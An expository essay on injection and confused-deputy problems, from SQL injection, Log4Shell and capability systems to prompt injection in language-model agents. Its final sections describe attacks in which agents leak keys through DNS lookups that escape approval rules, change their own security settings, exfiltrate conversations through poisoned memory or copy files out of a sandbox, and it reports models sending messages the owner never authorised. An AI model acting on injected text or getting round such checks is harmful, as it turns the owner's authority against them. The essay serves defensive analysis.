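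Li and colleagues found that at least 56 of 173 historical memory vulnerabilities in PHP involved violations that safe Rust alone would not prevent. They therefore redefined memory safety in terms of PHP's own variables and values. Under their definition, an operation may read or change only what its operands can reach, and may not create or preserve sharing between variables where PHP's rules forbid it. They proved that a core part of their Rust interpreter obeys this definition. The interpreter handled all 173 vulnerabilities safely and ran about 15% slower than the C version. As the weak thesis predicts, the leak could not be expressed in terms of slots and indices, but became preventable once those terms included PHP variables.

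Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, needed no mistake in memory management at any level. Log4j is a Java library that programs use to record events. It offered a feature called lookups, which replaced a short pattern with a value, so that `${java:version}` became the version of Java in use. This was handy in configuration files, but Log4j also searched the text of log messages for such patterns. One kind of lookup could fetch an object from a directory server anywhere on the network. An attack went roughly as follows:

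1. The attacker puts a lookup pattern into something the program is likely to log, such as a username.
2. The program logs the username, as its developers intended.
3. Log4j finds the pattern and contacts the server it names, which belongs to the attacker.
4. The server's reply leads the program to load and run code of the attacker's choice.

Every array access in this sequence is in bounds and every object is live. Java's memory-safety guarantees hold throughout, including while the attacker's code runs, and that code can read the program's files and data without violating them. A Rust library with the same feature would have the same vulnerability.

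Many developers had separated their own text from the user's. A typical call passes Log4j the template "Login by {}" and the username as separate arguments. But Log4j searched for lookups after inserting the username into the template, when the combined text no longer showed which characters came from the developer.

Log4j's maintainers fixed the flaw without having to recognise malicious messages. They first restricted the feature and then removed lookups from log messages, after which Log4j treated the same username as ordinary text. A firewall that blocked the server from connecting to unknown machines would also have prevented the download of code, whatever the log message contained.

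### How a prepared statement stops SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs query most databases. Suppose a website lets customers look up their invoices by name, and builds its query by joining strings:

```
"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

For the name Smith, the database receives a query for Smith's invoices. An attacker instead enters `' OR '1'='1`, and the database receives:

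```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest of the input becomes part of the condition. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition is true for every row, and the website returns everybody's invoices. The database executes the query correctly, but nothing in the query shows that the developer meant OR to be part of somebody's name.

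For years many developers tried to clean the input, for example by putting a backslash before each quotation mark. This works only if the cleaning code and the database decode the text the same way. With some Chinese character encodings, an attacker could supply a byte that the database combined with the added backslash into a single character, so the quotation mark could end the string.

A prepared statement avoids the problem by sending the query and the name separately. The program first sends the query with a placeholder:

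```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = ?
```

The database parses this into a tree, in which the condition is a comparison between the column `customer` and one value still to come. The program then sends the name, and the database puts it in the empty place without parsing it as SQL. If a and b are the parts of the query before and after the name x, the difference is:

- **Joined strings:** run(parse(a + x + b))
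- **Prepared statement:** run(parse(a + ? + b), x)

In the second line, the parser never receives x, so no value of x can change the parse tree. Given the attacker's text, the query searches for a customer named `' OR '1'='1` and presumably finds no match.

Prepared statements are the best counterexample to the strong thesis. SQL injection works through what the input means to the database, while the database, the language runtime and the kernel all behave as specified. A prepared statement stops every attack of this kind at the query where it is used, without examining what the input says. Unlike the earlier example, in which the owner protected the invoices by withholding the assistant's ability to send mail, this defence removes no function. Customers can still search for any name, including O'Brien.

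SQL injection is partly an attack on syntax, since it depends on a misplaced quotation mark, but the quotation mark matters only because of what it means in SQL, and the harm comes from the condition that follows it. A defender of the strong thesis might still call the attack syntactic. But if every attack that someone manages to prevent is then called syntactic, the strong thesis is true by definition and has no predictive value.

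The prepared statement closely resembles the hardware rule that memory may be writable or executable but never both. Under that rule, the processor blocks an attacker's instructions because of where they are in memory, regardless of what they would do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classes both as ways of separating instructions from data.

They also have similar limits. Attackers get around the hardware rule by reusing code already in memory. Similarly, a customer logged in and viewing invoice 1041 can request invoice 1042, which belongs to someone else. The prepared statement passes on 1042 as a harmless number, and the database returns the other customer's invoice unless the program checks who is asking. MITRE calls this flaw authorization bypass through a user-controlled key, and it rose from 30th place to 24th in the 2025 list.

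### What made these repairs possible

The repairs depended on a formal grammar, a boundary between code and data that could be set before the input arrived, and a parser that enforced that boundary.

| Case | Formal grammar | Boundary between code and data | What respects the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared statement | SQL | The placeholder in the query | The database parses the query without the value |
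| Writable or executable memory | The processor's instruction set | A permission on each region of memory | The processor checks it before executing an instruction |
| Log4j before the repair | The lookup patterns | The placeholder in the log message | Nothing: Log4j searched the combined text |

Log4j shows that a grammar and a boundary are not enough to prevent injection. The same problem can occur with SQL. Some database libraries only emulate prepared statements by escaping the value and joining the strings themselves, so safety again depends on the library and the database parsing the text identically.

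The boundary between code and data is sometimes hard to establish. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so a website that lets users choose the column to sort by needs another method, such as a list of permitted names. A browser that compiles a web page's JavaScript into machine code has to write instructions into memory and then execute them. It can switch the memory from writable to executable, but then the hardware rule offers no protection if an attacker has influenced what the compiler wrote.

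More often, developers don't use the repair. Prepared statements have been available for decades, but the number of recorded SQL injection flaws rose by almost 1,000 in MITRE's 2025 data. In 2026, SANS, a security training organisation, listed one in the core of WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames the culture of software companies rather than technical difficulty, which seems right for SQL injection. Rust's advantage is that its compiler applies the check by default, whereas a developer who joins two strings usually gets no warning.

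### Language-theoretic security

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, generalises these lessons to all input. Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others began to develop it around 2011. They argue that every input format is a language, and that input in effect programs the software that acts on it. They therefore recommend that developers define the set of valid inputs with a formal grammar and write a recogniser that accepts or rejects the whole input before any other code processes it. LangSec researchers call the common alternative a "shotgun parser", in which checks are scattered through the program and the program has already acted on some of the input by the time a check fails.

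They also advise making the grammar as simple as the task allows, for reasons from the theory of computation. For a regular language, such as the set of valid dates, a simple machine can decide in one pass whether an input belongs to it, and an algorithm can decide whether two such machines accept the same inputs. For context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as brackets within brackets, no algorithm can decide in general whether two grammars describe the same language. If the input can express arbitrary programs, no algorithm can decide in general whether processing it will finish.

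When parsers disagree, they create a security problem because one program often checks what another will execute. The backslash attack worked this way. SANS also listed a WordPress flaw called an interpretation conflict, in which two components read the same input differently. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in July 2026.

Some inputs have no suitable grammar. A recogniser can check that an email has a valid sender, date and list of recipients, but the body can be any text. "Forward all invoices to this address" might be an order to the reader or a quotation in a warning about fraud. No grammar classifies the sentence as code in one message and data in the other. A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder, because it receives instructions and material as one stream of text. LangSec's advice is to keep such input from controlling anything powerful,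 or to replace it with a simpler format, such as a form with a few fixed choices.

Even an ideal recogniser accepts a false statement if it is well formed. The forged Emulex announcement could have arrived as a form with the company's name, the date and the revised earnings in the correct fields, and a parser would have accepted it.

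## Capabilities and the confused deputy

The customer who requested invoice 1042 got it without any injection. The website had permission to read every invoice, and it used that permission to serve a customer who wasn't allowed to see this one. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority for them. The usual remedy is to build the system on capabilities, as seL4's designers did. Capabilities stop one common form of the attack, but a formal analysis from 2016 shows that other forms still work even when the system enforces capabilities without error.

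### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output.

Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its staff made the compiler record statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To let it write there, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed a program to write any file in its own directory. The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. The accident then went as follows:

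1. A user learned the name (SYSX)BILL and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for its home directory, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy considers the checks that the compiler might have made. It could have refused to write to any other directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write to SYSX, but that name did not exist when programmers wrote the output code, and somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. A check for BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have had to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

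Granting the compiler the licence made its output code wrong, even though the code had been correct when written and nobody had changed it. To notice this, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then it was not obvious what they should change.

Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler drawing authority from two sources. It ran with the user's authority, and its licence added authority over SYSX. The licence was intended for writing statistics, and the user's authority for writing debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not specify which authority to use, and the operating system granted the request if either was sufficient.

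Tymshare's first repair was a system call that let a program "switch hats" by selecting one of its two authorities before opening a file. If the compiler selected the user's authority, its request to open BILL would properly fail. This worked for the compiler, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file were already hard to follow, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

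### Naming and authorising in one act

In Hardy's preferred solution, the compiler receives a capability for the statistics file at installation. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. The compiler then writes statistics through its own capability and debugging output through the user's. It never looks up a name, and the system doesn't need to work out whose permission applies, because each capability both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it.

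The attack now fails at the first step because the user has no capability for BILL to pass to the compiler. A user who did have one could overwrite the billing records directly, without the compiler.

Unix users do something similar when they redirect a program's output to a file on the command line. The shell opens the file with the user's authority and passes the program a file descriptor, an open channel to that file. If the user isn't allowed to write to the file, the redirection fails before the program starts. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) regard file descriptors as nearly equivalent to capabilities.

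Their paper argues against the belief that capabilities and access lists are two ways of storing the same information. The belief is plausible because both kinds of system seem to store the access matrix, Butler Lampson's table of permissions with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. An access-list system stores each column with its file, and a capability system stores each row with its program, so the contents look identical.

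Miller and colleagues reply that access lists and capabilities differ in how a program refers to a file. An access list specifies which users the file's guardian should admit, but gives them no way to refer to the file, so they need a separate set of names. A program can then receive a name from one person and the permission to use it from another, and the operating system combines them when the program requests access. In Hardy's story, the name came from the user and the permission from Tymshare. A capability can combine the name and the permission, a property that the paper calls "no designation without authority" and that no access-list system can have.

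The paper also introduced the term ambient authority, for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program asks to open a file, it supplies only the file's name, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which account the program runs under. The program therefore can't reserve one permission for billing and another for the user's output, as it could if it had to present a particular key with each request. Miller and colleagues note that keys alone don't guarantee safety, since a badly written program might try every key it has until one works. If the name and the permission are joined, the program has no reason to do this.

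Capabilities can also divide authority more finely than access lists. Access lists usually name user accounts, so every program a person starts has that person's full authority. A capability system can treat each running program as a separate holder, as in the summarising design on seL4.

Systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. Hardy had instead expected capabilities to fill most of a computer's storage.

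### Deputies inside capability systems

Miller and colleagues claimed only that making designation and authority inseparable prevents one common type of confused deputy, in which an attacker designates a resource that the attacker isn't allowed to access. Even this claim holds only when programmers use capabilities to designate things, and they often don't.

In *Confused deputy*, Karp (July 2026) asked a mailing list of capability specialists whether anyone had proved that a capability system cannot contain the confused deputy vulnerability. William Leslie answered that a vulnerable system is easy to build, because a deputy can put its capabilities in a table and let the client choose an entry. The website with the invoices does something like this. It might hold a valid capability for the database, but the customer selects an invoice by number and can type any number.

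Mark Miller, first author of *Capability Myths Demolished*, agreed that its argument covers only deputies that use only capabilities for designation. He called this "such a severe restriction" that many normal deputies don't meet it. He thought most of these deputies are probably safe anyway, but the argument doesn't prove it.

An earlier thread by Karp (2019), *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, contains a less obvious case from Christopher Lemmer Webber. A blog has some posts that only holders of a special key can read. Its owner gives the key to a bot that posts comic versions of blog posts as comments. Anyone may point the bot at a post, and it also mails a copy to whoever asked. A stranger can therefore point it at a private post and receive the text. Because a post's identity is public while the permission to read it is separate, this recreates Hardy's situation inside a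 capability system. Kevin Reid attributed the problem to the bot using its key for people who had not shown any right to it.

### A formal definition

It was hard to determine how far capabilities protect deputies in general without a formal definition of the confused deputy attack. In *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) gave what they believe to be the first such definition.

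The paper uses a very small programming language. Memory consists of cells, each with an owner. A program is a sequence of blocks, and each block runs with the authority of some principal, such as a user or a system service. Principals are ordered by trust, and a block running as P may write to cell r only if P ≥ owner(r). One block is empty, and the adversary may fill it with any code, which then runs with the adversary's authority. Some cells are targets, which the adversary wants to change.

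Take a program with starting memory H. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if the following holds for every piece of adversary code a that lets the program run to completion, and for every target cell r. Let v be the value in r at the end. Then at least one of these is true:

- **No adversary control:** whatever other code the adversary had used, r would also have ended up containing v, provided the program finished.
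- **Direct adversary write:** some code running alone from H, with only the adversary's authority, could have put v into r.

An attack requires both conditions to fail, which means that the adversary has influenced the cell and could not have produced the result without the deputy. The definition ignores runs that stop early, so an adversary who only causes the deputy to halt does not count as having confused it.

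Rajani and colleagues then gave the language two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks a block's authority whenever the block writes to a cell. Under the capability rules, the system prevents a block from obtaining a write capability it isn't entitled to use. To do this, the system must check every value a block computes or receives, which would take a lot of computation in practice. But these checks make the model an idealised version of a capability system, so if capabilities fail in the model, a real implementation is unlikely to do better.

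The researchers proved that, under both sets of rules, no block can change a cell it is not authorised to change. The integrity theorem for seL4 gives the same kind of guarantee. But the access-control rules permit Hardy's attack, because the compiler was authorised to write to the billing file.

### Who chooses the target, the value or the branch

The first of their examples is a simplified version of Hardy's compiler. The adversary may write to two cells, `source` and `target`, and then the compiler runs with the highest authority. In slightly simplified notation, its code is:

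```
*target := compile(source)
```

The asterisk means the compiler writes to whichever cell `target` refers to. Under the access-control rules, the adversary stores a reference to the billing file in `target`. Two different source programs then leave different results in the billing file, so the adversary has control. The adversary could not have written either result there directly, so both conditions fail and this is an attack.

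Under the capability rules, the adversary's code stops as soon as it tries to produce a write capability for the billing file. It can store in `target` only capabilities for cells it is already allowed to write to, and the second condition holds for those. This proves that Hardy's solution works here.

In the second example, the deputy chooses the target itself:

```
protected := input
```

Suppose `protected` initially contains 0, and the adversary may write to `input` but not to `protected`. If the adversary stores 42 in `input`, `protected` ends up containing 42, and if the adversary stores 41, it ends up containing 41. This is also an attack, because the adversary controls the final value of `protected` but could not have written it alone. The capability rules don't prevent it, because the deputy properly holds the capability for `protected` and receives only a number from the adversary.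 Rajani and colleagues suggest SQL injection through a web server as a real example.

The third example doesn't even copy a value from the adversary:

```
if flag then protected := 41 else protected := 42
```

The adversary may write only to `flag`. Both numbers are in the deputy's own code, and the deputy is entitled to write either of them. But by setting `flag`, the adversary decides which one ends up in the cell.

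Rajani and colleagues say that the adversary designates the target explicitly in the first example and implicitly in the other two. In the 2026 thread, Karp gave a narrower definition, in which a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else". By that definition, the second and third programs are not confused deputies, because the deputy chose the cell, and the case for capabilities is almost unaffected. Karp's definition is probably closer to what Hardy meant, but the cell contains the wrong value under either one.

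### When capabilities are enough

Rajani and colleagues also asked under which conditions capabilities stop every attack that their definition covers. Their Theorem 4 gives two. Call a cell high if the adversary may not write to it directly. The trusted blocks must not contain a capability for any high target cell in their code, and no cell in the starting memory may contain one either. (They exempt some blocks from the first condition, as described below.)

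The second condition covers the case where a cell the adversary may write to, `slot`, already contains a capability for a protected cell when the program starts. Suppose the deputy executes `*slot := input`. The adversary leaves `slot` alone and puts 42 in `input`, and the deputy writes 42 to the protected cell. The capability rules would have stopped the adversary from storing that capability in `slot`, but the adversary doesn't need to store it for this attack to work.

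A trusted block could obtain a capability for a high target only from its own code, the starting memory or the adversary. The two conditions exclude the first two sources, and the capability rules prevent the adversary from obtaining such a capability to pass on. So neither the adversary nor any trusted block can write to a high target, and the target's value cannot change.

These restrictions are safe, but they prevent the deputy from doing its work. Unless Tymshare did not care what happened to the statistics file, Hardy's repaired compiler would violate the first condition, because it keeps a capability for that file. A program that always writes 1 to a protected cell also violates the condition, even though no adversary can influence the result. People use deputies because deputies have authority that their clients lack. Rajani and colleagues call the restrictions "extremely strong" and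 say they make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

### Following influence through a program

Their alternative is provenance tracking, which records where each value came from. The system labels each value with the most trusted principal that is no more trusted than any of the owners of the cells the program read to compute it. A constant in the program's code gets the most trusted label. If a program adds a number from a trusted cell to one from the adversary's cell, the sum gets the adversary's label.

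The system also keeps a label for the program's current position, called pc after the processor's program counter. When the program enters a branch of an `if` or the body of a loop, the system lowers pc to account for the condition's label, then restores pc when the program leaves that code.

Suppose a block running as P writes a value v to a cell r through a reference w. It needs the usual permission, P ≥ owner(r), and must also satisfy

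label(w) ⊓ label(v) ⊓ pc ≥ owner(r)

The symbol ⊓ stands for the greatest lower bound, which is the lowest label when one label is lower than the others. The target, the value and the decision to write must therefore all be at least as trustworthy as the cell's owner.

In the compiler example, the check fails because w came from the adversary's cell `target`. In the second example, w is trustworthy, but v came from `input`. In the third, w and v are both trustworthy because they are in the deputy's own code, but pc has the label of `flag`. Leaving pc out makes the method much easier to implement, but it then misses the third attack.

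| What the adversary controls | Access control | Capabilities | Provenance without pc | Full provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | Allows the attack | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| The value written | Allows the attack | Allows the attack | Stops it | Stops it |
| The branch taken | Allows the attack | Allows the attack | Allows the attack | Stops it |
| The value, with a capability left in memory | Allows the attack | Allows the attack | Stops it | Stops it |

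By Theorem 6, full provenance tracking prevents all confused-deputy attacks in the model, whatever the program or starting memory. Like a prepared statement, it does not examine the content of the adversary's input. The number 42 is acceptable from a trusted cell but not from the adversary's, regardless of whether 42 is a good value.

It achieves this by forbidding all untrusted influence, including influence that people want. An online shop has to store customers' orders in its database, and every order comes from someone the shop doesn't trust. Full provenance tracking would also halt a program that copies a less trusted cell to a more trusted one, even when there is no adversary.

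*Type-Confusion Security* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a less artificial case, a blockchain exchange for digital tokens. To place an order, a customer supplies a function that the exchange can call to collect payment. An attacker supplies the exchange's own payout function, so the exchange pays the attacker when it should be collecting money. Anyone in such a system can name any function, even without the authority to use it. Real attacks of this type have cost millions of dollars.

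Ren and colleagues add a check at the moment of the call. When the exchange calls a function that a customer chose, it passes on the information that the choice was untrusted, and the payout function accepts only calls from trusted contexts. Their proof, verified by the proof assistant Lean, shows that with such checks an attacker who breaks the language's typing rules can achieve no more than one who obeys them. The checks run only in honest code, because the attacker's machine may not perform them.

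A real system has more ways to influence a value than the small language does. Programs communicate through queues, timers and shared files, and a label that gets lost on the way gives no protection. In *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, Gallo (2026) proves a general result for any system with a complete record of causes, but makes whoever builds the system responsible for ensuring that the record is complete. The theorem does not cover physical and covert channels that the record omits.

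### Endorsed regions

Some untrusted influence is necessary, so Rajani and colleagues let programmers mark a block as endorsed when the deputy is meant to act on the adversary's input. Their revised definition applies the two conditions only to stretches of the program with no endorsed block. Inside an endorsed block, the system still checks ordinary write permission but not provenance.

They demonstrate this with a fuller version of the compiler, which has to charge for its services:

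```
*target := compile(source)
billing_file := billing(source)
```

The user is not allowed to write to the billing file but can legitimately influence its contents, because a longer source program may cost more to compile. The programmer therefore puts only the second line in an endorsed block, which lets it record the charge. The first line stays unendorsed, so a user who names the billing file as the output still triggers the check there.

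The definition does not cover the function `billing`. If `billing` charges by the line, a user can put an entire program on one line and be charged for only that line. The endorsed block has still done exactly what its code specifies, and Theorem 6 holds. Whether the user has cheated depends on what Tymshare meant to charge for. A programmer can improve the function by counting characters instead, but only after thinking of this trick.

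An attacker may therefore hope to use an endorsed block to do what the checks prevent elsewhere. Designers can keep such blocks few and small, but they cannot do without them. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement is dangerous but call it indispensable. Every system call is an example of endorsement, because it lets an untrusted program change the kernel's state.

Gallo's model needs a similar exception, because an action with several causes may ordinarily use only the permissions that all of its causes carry. The user's request carries no permission for the billing file, so debugging output that results from the request cannot go there. But the request also helps cause every entry in the statistics file, which the user may not write to either. Somebody therefore has to authorise the combination explicitly before the compiler can record statistics about the user's program.

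### What a perfect capability kernel leaves open

If Tymshare had run its compiler on seL4, with capabilities distributed as Hardy recommends, the user could not have made the compiler overwrite the billing records with debugging output. seL4's integrity proof would support that claim down to the kernel's code. This arrangement would improve on an access-list system with an equally correct kernel.

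The statistics would still depend on whatever programs people submit. A user could make an obscure language feature look popular by compiling thousands of programs that use it. The kernel would correctly permit each write, because the compiler has a capability for the statistics file. seL4's noninterference theorem could rule out this influence only if the flow policy forbade any flow of information from users to the statistics file, which would also prevent the compiler from collecting the statistics.

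The protection also depends on the layer at which people name things. When the email assistant asks the mail program to send a message, the only object it designates at the kernel's interface is the channel between the two programs, and it has a capability for that channel. The recipient's address is part of the data passed through the channel. The mail program uses that address to designate a person, and a stranger can supply an address just by writing it down. Designation and authority are therefore inseparable at the kernel's interface but separate one layer higher.

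The mail program could restore the connection by issuing its own capabilities, one for each correspondent, and refusing to send to any address that arrives as text. This would have the same effect as limiting mail to people in the address book. Existing agent software often falls far short of this. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) criticises common frameworks for treating an agent's access to a tool as authorisation for what the agent does with it.

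Even with one capability per correspondent, the stranger could try to influence which correspondent receives the invoices, or what a legitimate message says. Capabilities failed to stop the same attacks in the small language, where the targets were the branch and the value. Provenance labels could stop them if the owner were willing to block all influence of email on outgoing messages. An owner who wants replies to incoming mail has to endorse some of that influence, and then needs a rule for which replies are acceptable.

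Sometimes nobody can write the rule that a system would need to enforce. In Karp's 2019 thread, Reid considered a teacher who can mute students in an online classroom. One student falsely accuses another of disrupting the class, and the teacher mutes the accused. Reid called the teacher a confused deputy "of the ordinary human type". Reid argued that treating this as a security bug in the formal sense would require a specification of what the teacher does, which cannot exist because the system relies on the teacher's judgement. A kernel could guarantee that only the teacher can mute anyone, but a student could still make the false accusation through a channel that students are supposed to have.

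## Prompt injection in language-model agents

The email assistant relies on its language model to choose which tool to call and what to pass to it, and both choices depend on text that may have come from anyone.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software represents as numbers. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

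P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

The runtime picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The model receives the email assistant's whole list of messages as one sequence of tokens, including the standing instructions, the owner's request and the stranger's email.

The runtime marks where each part begins and what role its source has. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, describe three roles in OpenAI's chatbot: system messages rank highest, then user messages, then tool output. The role and boundary markers are tokens too, but a runtime can strip anything that looks like a marker from incoming mail so that the sender can't forge one.

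The boundary between the owner's text and a stranger's can be as exact as the placeholder in a prepared statement. But a database parses the query before it receives the value, whereas a language model processes the tokens on both sides of the boundary with the same computation. The stranger's text has to influence the output, or the model could not summarise it. Developers train the model on examples in which higher-ranked text takes precedence, so it learns to give that text more weight, but no part of the system enforces this.

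Apps in ChatGPT could abuse the ranks themselves. Since late 2025, other companies have been able to offer apps that run inside a chat, and by May 2026 there were 888 such apps. All the apps in a conversation share one text with the user. Wang and colleagues found an undocumented option that let an app add text with system rank and hide it from the user. In one demonstration, a malicious app planted an instruction about hotels. When the user later asked a legitimate booking app for a hotel in Tokyo, the model searched in Osaka. Removing the option would stop apps from claiming system rank this way, but their text would still be in the shared conversation.

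Attacks can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the user types text meant to override higher-ranked instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker places the text in material that reaches the model through a tool, such as an email, a web page or a file. OpenAI uses these definitions in its GPT-5.6 system card, its published account of the model's tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect injection is the more serious threat to an agent's owner, because it lets the attacker use the owner's authority.

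### An inherently confusable deputy

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. It gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. This looks like SQL injection, and David C has seen many experienced web developers treat it that way and then expect to find an equivalent of the prepared statement.

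David C argues that a language model does not distinguish between instructions and data, because it only ever predicts the next token. Developers can try to detect injections, train the model to prefer its real instructions, or highlight which text is data, but all of these impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could no longer be confused once users had to pass it a capability for the output file, but no comparable change to a model's inputs removes the risk that text will alter its behavior in unintended ways. Developers should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and should limit the damage with ordinary code. If the remaining risk is too high, they should not use a language model for the task.

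One rule David C recommends is that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. The rule comes from a discussion between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Applied strictly, it would prevent the email assistant from summarising the whole inbox at once, since the stranger has no right to read the owner's other mail.

The argument shows that next-token prediction offers no guarantee against prompt injection, but not that attacks must succeed often, because a model can learn a distinction that its architecture does not enforce. David C is suitably cautious in concluding that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way prepared statements fixed SQL injection. The claim that SQL injection is now rare on websites is harder to accept, given that it ranks second on MITRE's list. But if developers still neglect a complete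 remedy after decades, the warning about a flaw that has none is more worrying.

### Instructions that an agent should follow

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that useful data is full of instructions, which makes it difficult to forbid a model from following any instruction it finds in data. An agent that has to use an unfamiliar booking service must follow the service's documentation to know what to send and where. Agents also follow links on web pages and load published "skills", which are files of instructions written for them.

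A workable rule against prompt injection would have to identify the instructions in the data and determine which ones the agent should follow. Control-flow integrity does something similar for conventional programs by restricting where they may jump next, but nobody has an equivalent for agents.

Even if an agent never followed instructions found in the data it reads, false statements in that data could still manipulate it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether that is true. An agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore real approvals.

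One test of how well existing defences handle claims of authorisation used 4,200 pairs of work emails that differ in one clause. In one pair, the first email says that company policy has pre-authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, and the second says only that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, could barely tell the paired emails apart. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is not surprising, since the difference depends on what the user had authorised, and the detectors received only the email.

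The models also had the user's request, but still did badly. When the user had asked only for a summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught it to resist the typical wording of attacks rather than to consider what the user had delegated.

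In another test, newer models received an email in which a colleague asked for an internal task that the owner had authorised and a message to an outsider that the owner had not authorised. Nobody was trying to deceive the agent. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the owner stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Some apparent weakness against attackers is therefore a failure to guess limits that the owner never stated.

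### Eleven attacks on agents in use

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies its eleven attacks by which of five security principles they violated. Two of these are complete mediation and secure information flow. The third, least privilege, gives a component only the permissions its task needs, and the fourth, tamper resistance, protects the trusted computing base from modification. The fifth, "human weak link", requires designers to allow for people who approve or configure things wrongly. All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, so the table lists only the other principles.

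| Target or name | What the attacker's text led to | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private data hidden in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | A coding agent put its file system on the internet | Least privilege |
| Devin, secret leaks | The agent sent out passwords and keys | Least privilege |
| Cursor | A code editor leaked credentials after reading a support ticket | Least privilege |
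| Claude Code | A coding agent leaked keys through network name lookups | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory | The app copied later conversations to the attacker | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | A coding agent changed its own security settings | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | A script in the victim's browser stole the login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A terminal obeyed control codes in the model's output | Complete mediation |
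| ChatGPT Operator | A browsing agent pasted personal data into the attacker's page | Human weak link |
| AI ClickFix | An agent pasted a command from a web page and ran it | Least privilege, human weak link |

ChatGPT's memory feature keeps facts about the user for later conversations. An attacker could use a document or web page to plant an instruction there that made the Mac app send everything the user discussed from then on to the attacker's server, by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. Even if the user opened the document or page only once, the instruction stayed in memory, which the app treated as the user's own preferences.

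Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required a person's approval before running many commands that can send data out, but not `ping`, which tests whether another machine responds. The computer first has to look up that machine's name, and the lookup can carry data to whoever runs the server for that name. The developers wanted to control data leaving the machine, but they wrote their rule about commands.

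The count of eleven out of eleven is less striking than it sounds, because every indirect injection already involves a forbidden flow of information, in which untrusted text influences an action it should not. The other classifications are somewhat loose, since the written accounts of the ChatGPT and Cursor cases name principles that the summary of all eleven omits. Ten of the attacks come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, who demonstrates weaknesses in commercial products. They show what was possible in those products but aren't a sample of what criminals do.

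### What a patch can close

Some prompt injections ultimately exploit an ordinary software flaw, which developers can patch. Microsoft (2026) described two such flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents.

One flaw in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel was in a search function. In Microsoft's demonstration, an agent looked for hotels in a city the user named. The model passed the city's name to the function, which inserted it into a line of Python code and executed the line. An attacker who could influence the model could get it to pass program code instead, and the computer running the agent would execute that code. The developers had anticipated this and blocked a list of dangerous names, but the list was incomplete. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) classifies the flaw as code injection and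 gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

The other flaw concerned a sandbox in which the agent could run code safely. A helper function copied files from the sandbox to the host computer, and somebody had accidentally marked it as a tool for the model. An injected instruction could therefore have the agent write a harmful file in the sandbox and, without breaking the sandbox's isolation, use the tool to copy it to a folder from which the host runs programs at the next login.

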